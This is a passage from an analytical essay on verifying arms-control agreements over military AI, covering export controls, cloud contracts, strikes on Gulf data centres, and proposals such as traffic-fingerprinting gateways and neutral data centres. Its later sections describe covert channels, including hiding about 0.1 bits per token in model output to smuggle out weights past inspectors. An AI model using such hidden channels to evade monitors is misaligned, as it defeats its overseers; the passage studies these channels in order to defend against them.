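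The controls cover technology only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance or function. They cover software if it was "specially designed or modified" for such an item. A general algorithm used to train the vehicle detector would almost never meet these tests, because it has too many other uses. Raw video of a road probably would not either. But labelling the vehicles as tanks, launchers and trucks gives the dataset a more specific purpose, which SIPRI argues can help officials decide whether it is controlled. Many arms producers label their own data or commission a dataset, which makes the decision easier.

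Information in the public domain is generally exempt from export controls. A company could download a public detection model and open-source pictures of tanks without a licence. If it then used them to train its own targeting model and sold that model abroad, the new model might be controlled even though all its inputs were public. States can also control items that are not on their control lists, for example when the buyer would use them for military purposes in a country under a UN arms embargo.

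Exporting governments learn from licence applications who is sending what to whom, which would be useful to a verifier. But software and data cross borders without passing through customs, so enforcement relies on audits and digital forensics. SIPRI notes that some researchers and companies may not realise they are exporters. Mantellassi and Persi Paoli point out that governments also disagree about what counts as an export in the cloud. Under US dual-use rules, for instance, storing unclassified technology on a foreign server is not an export if the owner encrypts it end to end to an approved standard and keeps it out of Russia and countries under a US arms embargo.

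More fundamentally, a state exports nothing when it trains a weapon at home on its own footage, so export controls would not reveal whether it was complying with a treaty. They could slow the spread of targeting data to other countries, which is what Khlaaf and colleagues had in mind.

Export controls could obstruct an inspection. American arms-export rules treat showing controlled technical data to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. A company might therefore need a licence before letting an international inspector examine a military customer's model. SIPRI suggests that states name the end uses that should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons. A treaty could name those uses and also exempt disclosures to inspectors.

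### What a provider may pass on

American law does not generally stop a cloud company from looking at data on its own servers, but its contracts set tighter limits. The Pentagon's standard terms for cloud services forbid a contractor to access or disclose government data without authorisation. The contractor may use information it generates by storing or processing that data, but only to run the service. This limit does not cover business records, such as financial records. Such records helped Microsoft's reviewers look into Unit 8200, but a foreign verifier would have no right to see them. Classified contracts can also impose much stricter secrecy.

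According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the United States requires its cloud contractors to keep government data inside the country or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises an exception. A verifier in Europe or the Gulf is therefore unlikely to find much American military data on local commercial servers.

A provider can enforce its own terms of service, as Microsoft did, but it may have promised its military customers more than its ordinary ones. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) notes that some US government contracts require companies to keep providing essential services during a crisis. A company that suspected a treaty violation might be unable to suspend the service or tell anyone outside the government about it. For providers to act as monitors, states would have to change the contracts and the related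 secrecy rules.

### When a data centre becomes a target

The risk of physical attack gives companies another reason to keep quiet about military customers. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*.

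The damage spread far beyond military users. Inverarity (2026) reports in *The world’s internet infrastructure is under threat* that two payment companies and several banks had disruptions, and that the taxi and delivery platform Careem needed 48 hours to restore its services fully. On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that most customers had already moved elsewhere.

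Iranian state television linked the attack to the centres' role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether the buildings had any military use. On 11 March Iran's Tasnim news agency listed dozens of other sites in the region, including Microsoft and Google data centres, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". Hickey and colleagues cite reports that American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

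Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. According to Just Security's analysis, a contract between Amazon and a military does not make a data centre a target, because the particular building has to serve the military. An attacker in doubt must presume that the building is civilian and may not attack it to resolve the doubt. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the Iranian strikes on data centres likely war crimes. Just Security's analysis concludes more cautiously that the strikes were unlawful if the centres had no current or planned military use, which public information does not settle.

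According to the same analysis, a data centre can become a target if it runs or updates a military model during the war, but not merely because somebody once trained the model there. Evidence of a regular flow of footage and retraining, which would help a verifier recognise military work, could therefore also help an attacker justify a strike.

Civilians who share the building have uncertain legal protection. The United States and Israel treat a building that qualifies as a military target as a single target, so an attacker need not count the civilian servers inside as collateral damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count them and take feasible steps to spare them. Under the US and Israeli view, a hospital with servers in the building could lose legal protection for them if a verifier reported that one rented rack was training drone software, although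 the attacker would still have to consider foreseeable harm to patients.

Better information about what a data centre processes could also help protect it from attack. Buzatu (2026) points out in *Bombing Clouds* that neither attackers nor outside observers can easily tell what a particular site is processing. If inspectors had confirmed that the Gulf centres did no military work, Iran would have had a weaker excuse for attacking them. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicise that their sites are civilian and to consider labelling military workloads to keep them separate from civilian ones. Such labels would make verification much easier, but companies would have to guard them closely, because a leaked list of labelled sites would be very useful to an enemy.

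Buzatu recommends separating military from civilian clouds as far as possible, and the law of armed conflict already requires states to take feasible precautions of this kind. South Korea keeps sensitive defence documents and operational plans in a dedicated centre, and when North Korea attacked the centre in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. If other militaries did the same, civilian data and services would be safer and verifiers would have fewer buildings to consider. But verifiers could no longer get usage records from a commercial provider.

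## Whether a state can be monitored without exposing its secrets

A military that keeps its data in its own cloud can decide whether outsiders see any records. Before agreeing, it will want to know what else an inspector could learn from them. Access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Arms control specialists call this the transparency-security trade-off.

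Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. They reason that fear of cheating can't explain this alone, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting the rival look everywhere. States refuse because the rival would also see things unrelated to the agreement.

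### A lower and an upper limit on access

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out a discount for the future, the condition is

[*q* + *d*(1 − *q*)] · *S* ≥ *q* · *B* − *k*

where *q* is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, *d* the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, *S* the most the other side can offer the state for complying, *B* what the new weapons would gain it compared with getting caught, and *k* the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

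Suppose *S* is 2.5, *B* is 10 and *k* is 0.5. If secret arming succeeds a fifth of the time, monitoring has to detect at least 50 per cent of failed attempts. If secret arming succeeds a quarter of the time, the minimum rises to 73 per cent. Cheating that works quickly therefore requires closer monitoring, which is a problem for an agreement that a software update can break.

There is also an upper limit. Beyond some level of access, the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

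*d*(needed) ≤ *d*(safe).

If inspections in the example become dangerous above 60 per cent, only the first case leaves room for an agreement. When satellites and spies already provide the detection needed, the states can avoid the problem by skipping inspections.

When no level of access satisfies both sides, a state protecting other secrets can appear to be hiding weapons, as Iraq did. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so inspectors investigating the concealment would have learned about his security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A defence ministry that refuses to open its data store might likewise be protecting its radar sites, and its rival could wrongly take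 the refusal as evidence of a violation.

Negotiators can sometimes redesign inspections to protect secrets. In the talks that led to the 1987 missile treaty, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections and on a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power. According to a New Books Network summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that leadership changes and other domestic upheavals can make arms control possible.

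Coe and Vaynman also examine the failed attempts to limit armies and air forces between the world wars, when Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were. The cases show that the trade-off arises in very different settings. They are less useful for judging how often it was decisive, because all these negotiations had other problems.

The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect a modest number to make little difference, but a high rate would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even while complying. Monitoring cloud records could easily produce a high rate, since most of the activity it flagged would be civilian.

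### What a store of sensor data exposes

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for capabilities that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian ones, because inspectors have to search more places more closely. It also gets worse when unrelated secrets are kept in the same place. Military sensor data has all these characteristics. For example, an archive of drone video fits in a rack, resembles a traffic department's archive, and contains both the evidence an inspector needs and information useful to an enemy.

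| What inspectors see | What it might show about compliance | What else it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place of each recording | Whether drones still film in a prohibited area | Which areas the army watches and which it neglects |
| Class names and labelling instructions | Whether the software learns to recognise people | Enemy vehicles it has not yet learned to recognise |
| Test results | Whether the model does what the state declared | Camouflage or weather that defeats it |
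| Original video | Whether the labels are accurate | The range and sharpness of the cameras |
| Daily upload volume | Whether the army has stopped collecting | A sudden loss of drones or radio links |

Even a small sample of drone footage can reveal which areas a state rarely watches. Suppose inspectors see one frame, with its position, from each of 500 randomly selected flights. A district that receives 1 per cent of all flights would be missing from only about one sample in 150, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066. If a district is missing, the inspectors can be fairly sure that drones seldom go there, and an enemy who learned this could hide tanks there. Deleting the coordinates helps only partly, because roads and buildings in the picture can identify the place.

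A state could also delay sharing its data, as Ukraine already does with the footage it shares with allies. Delay protects drone crews, who move often, better than it protects a radar or border camera that stays in one place for years. It also slows detection, which is a serious drawback when a software update can convert a whole fleet.

Records about chips expose less than records about footage, but the location of the chips can also be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest putting a military's monitored computers in containers that it can move to undisclosed places. The monitoring equipment could still reveal where a container is. If several sensors recorded the exact time at which a loud noise or an electromagnetic pulse reached them, an analyst could compare the times and calculate the sensors' locations.

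### Better tools for monitoring and for spying

Newer technology could ease the problem by collecting more information with less intrusion, but Vaynman (2021) finds in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that the effect depends on the tool. She asks how much the tool reveals without the monitored state's consent, whether it makes concealment easier, and whether it allows "demonstrable control", meaning that the two sides can limit what it collects and prove that they have kept to the limit.

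A host state can control what a mounted camera records more closely than what a human inspector sees. It can fix the camera's direction and resolution, but it can't stop an inspector from looking around or verify what the inspector remembers.

She rates small satellites best. They collect the same images with or without an agreement, and because commercial pictures already show where many bases are, an inspector who visits one learns less new information. Drones are more troublesome. A state that let a rival's drone fly over its territory could not be sure it recorded only what the agreement allowed, and the rival could prove this only by revealing how the drone worked. Even piloted flights with agreed sensors caused suspicion. In November 2020, the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which permitted such flights, after critics complained that Russia was using them to study American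 infrastructure.

Vaynman expects AI, on balance, to make agreements less likely. AI helps analysts search large numbers of images, but the monitored state can't predict what a rival will infer by running its software on records that look harmless. The rival will not want to open that software for examination. AI can also produce convincing fake images, which would help a state hide violations.

In 2021 she could still discount some of AI's benefits because image-recognition software failed in strange ways. The software has since improved greatly, so it is a better monitoring tool, but the fear of unexpected inferences is also more reasonable.

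She proposes that rivals develop specialised monitoring tools together from the start, as American and Soviet experts sometimes did during the Cold War. Otherwise, she suggests, arms control may continue to rely mainly on cameras and human eyes, because everyone understands what they can collect.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the dispute to show how hard it is to agree on what counts as enough verification. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and every inspection was also an opportunity to spy.

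Neither number would have brought certainty. If instruments had recorded 50 ambiguous events in a year, one of them a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would have had a 6 per cent chance of visiting the right site with three inspections and a 14 per cent chance with seven. Choosing the most suspicious events would have improved their chances. Daley argues that each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

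Daley draws three warnings from this history for a possible US-China agreement to declare large AI training runs. His example concerns computing power, but the warnings apply at least as well to data. The first is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

His second warning extends Vaynman's analysis. A rival that combined a laboratory's regular reports of chip use with satellite images, power data and job advertisements might work out when the laboratory ran its experiments. The rival can also keep the reports and reanalyse them years later with better software, so a state deciding what to disclose has to guess what others will be able to infer with future tools.

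The third warning, from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that measurements can narrow a dispute about whether verification is adequate but can't settle it. Opponents of a test ban correctly argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Supporters replied that such a test would be difficult to carry out and that a state would face serious consequences if caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but the choice between them still depended on how much risk each side was willing to take.

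According to Daley, these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which increases its rival's doubt. Politicians in the rival country use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. For instance, if a ministry removed the locations from its drone footage, critics abroad could call the remaining evidence worthless and demand the locations.

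The 1987 missile treaty suggests that governments can escape this spiral, since the United States eventually accepted less access than it had first demanded. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws a similar lesson from nuclear arms control, advising negotiators to avoid worst-case thinking and proposing an exchange of verification experts.

Daley proposes designing monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the monitored state check what they collect. He calls this property "filterability" and thinks no one has proven that a system could achieve it against a determined government. There are several technical proposals for approximating it.

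### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves an AI data centre. Every cable to the outside would pass through a gateway device.

The device first removes places where the host could hide a message. Network packets contain some nearly arbitrary numbers that the host could use as a code, so the device overwrites them with random ones. To prevent either side from choosing the random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the host could otherwise encode a message in the gaps between them.

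The host keeps the data, and the inspectors receive only a hash of it. A splitter on the inspectors' fibre-optic cable diverts some of the light back to the host, so the host can confirm that only hashes are leaving.

Later, the inspectors select some of the hashes. The host sends the matching data to a secure facility, where computers hash it again and rerun the declared work to see whether it gives the same output. If the host has misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 at random gives about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96).

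Besides the hashes, the host reveals little more than the rough amount and timing of its traffic. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, because each side can watch the other's equipment through optical splitters. The inspectors do have to trust that the building has no hidden radio or extra cable, and checking for these would take separate physical monitoring.

The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second and point to existing equipment that does parts of the job at 100 gigabits a second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

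The largest remaining gap is in the output of AI models. A language model can produce slightly different text when it reruns the same job, because of tiny rounding differences in the chips. Inspectors have to tolerate some variation, and a host could use it to smuggle out about 0.1 bits of hidden information with each token. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that amounts to

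200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 megabits a second.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this would be enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. A vehicle detector is far smaller, with 55.7 million weights in the largest of the public detection models described earlier. At 16 bits per weight, smuggling out that model would take 22 seconds, or about 74 minutes from a cluster of 1,000 chips.

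These worst cases assume that the host controls all the output and runs every chip at full capacity. Software that gives exactly the same answer to the same input every time would close most of the gap, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released. Until inspectors can rely on such software, the method protects much better against the theft or secret export of a huge model than of a small military one.

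### A data centre that neither side controls

The inspectors need somewhere to check the data behind the hashes without seeing it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the rival states would build, maintain and guard together. The host would send its encrypted footage, code and weights there, and computers inside would check that these match the earlier hashes. The computers would then run test programs on them, such as one that searches a training set for labelled people, and release only the results.

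Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third-party monitor could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complied. But a state may doubt that the monitor is impartial, or fear that a rival has infiltrated it, as the CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. The neutral data centre would automate the monitor's role but would raise the same suspicions.

The results can also leak secrets. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, but a rival could learn which areas the army had filmed by asking whether the archive includes footage from each of 1,000 squares on a map. The host would therefore want to read every test program in advance, but the inspectors would want to keep some of the test secret so the host couldn't prepare for it.

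Harack and colleagues would let both sides examine the verification system and keep only some of the test data secret. This would prevent the obvious version of the map question. But a program that compared the archive with secret reference pictures could still reveal locations if the pictures showed particular bridges or crossroads. The two sides would need to limit both the number and kind of questions.

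Both militaries would have to trust the centre's hardware, software and guards with some of their most valuable data. Harack and colleagues warn that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the world's most capable hackers. They wrote in 2025 that no civilian AI data centre was believed to be secure against a serious attempt by a capable state. A neutral centre would be an especially attractive target, and researchers still have to work out how to build one.

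### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is further along, since some leading AI chips already include it. The data stays encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the processor, where the machine's operator cannot read it. The chip then issues inspectors a digitally signed statement containing fingerprints of the program and the dataset.

Harack and colleagues think states could produce fingerprints this way instead of with network equipment, or could use both. The host would reveal the signed statements and, later, the results of tests in the neutral data centre.

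The inspectors would have to trust the chip and the company that made it. China might not accept a signature from an Nvidia chip, and the United States might not accept one from a Huawei chip. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway to avoid this problem.

Extra monitoring equipment can also put secrets at risk. Harack and colleagues note that someone who measures a chip's power draw 1,000 times a second may be able to extract data even when the chip uses confidential computing. Averaging the readings over longer periods would be safer, but inspectors would learn less about what the chip was doing.

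Confidential computing already has commercial uses, but Harack and colleagues want research into whether it can resist the most sophisticated attacks. New verification features would take several years to reach a large share of the world's AI chips, while separate devices attached to the network might take only months of focused work.

### From matching records to judging them

An agreement not to compile labelled images of people for targeting would be a good test of these methods. In a hypothetical case, a ministry declares a training run, and the fingerprints confirm that it used the declared dataset and code. In the neutral data centre, a program checks the image inside every labelled box for a person, in case the ministry has replaced the word "person" with a code number, and reports 40,000 labelled people.

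The ministry might be building a weapon that hunts soldiers, training rescue drones to find flood victims, or teaching an armed drone to recognise civilians so that it can avoid them. The program's count of the boxes can't distinguish between these uses. Somebody would have to examine the code that acts on the detections, or perhaps orders and contracts, and then decide whether the agreement forbids that use. Cankaya and colleagues leave this decision outside their design.

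A limit on computing power would be easier to check, because rerunning a job can show how many operations it required. A rule that a program can apply without knowing the job's purpose, such as a ban on labelling people in any military dataset, would be easier to check too. But that ban would also prohibit the rescue drones and the software that spares civilians.

All three methods also work only at known sites, so they would miss a small detector trained on an undeclared workstation. They are better suited to large planning systems, which would be harder to move out of declared data centres.

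Even using a declared centre would require a defence ministry to send recent combat footage to a building that its enemy helped to guard. That is hard to imagine during a war, and Harack and colleagues remain pessimistic about detailed rules for AI weapons partly because such information is sensitive. Starting with old footage would be easier.

States could test the equipment without sharing any military data. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's verification system. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. American and Chinese engineers could, for example, build a small gateway together, run civilian traffic-camera video through it, and have each team try to smuggle something past the other.
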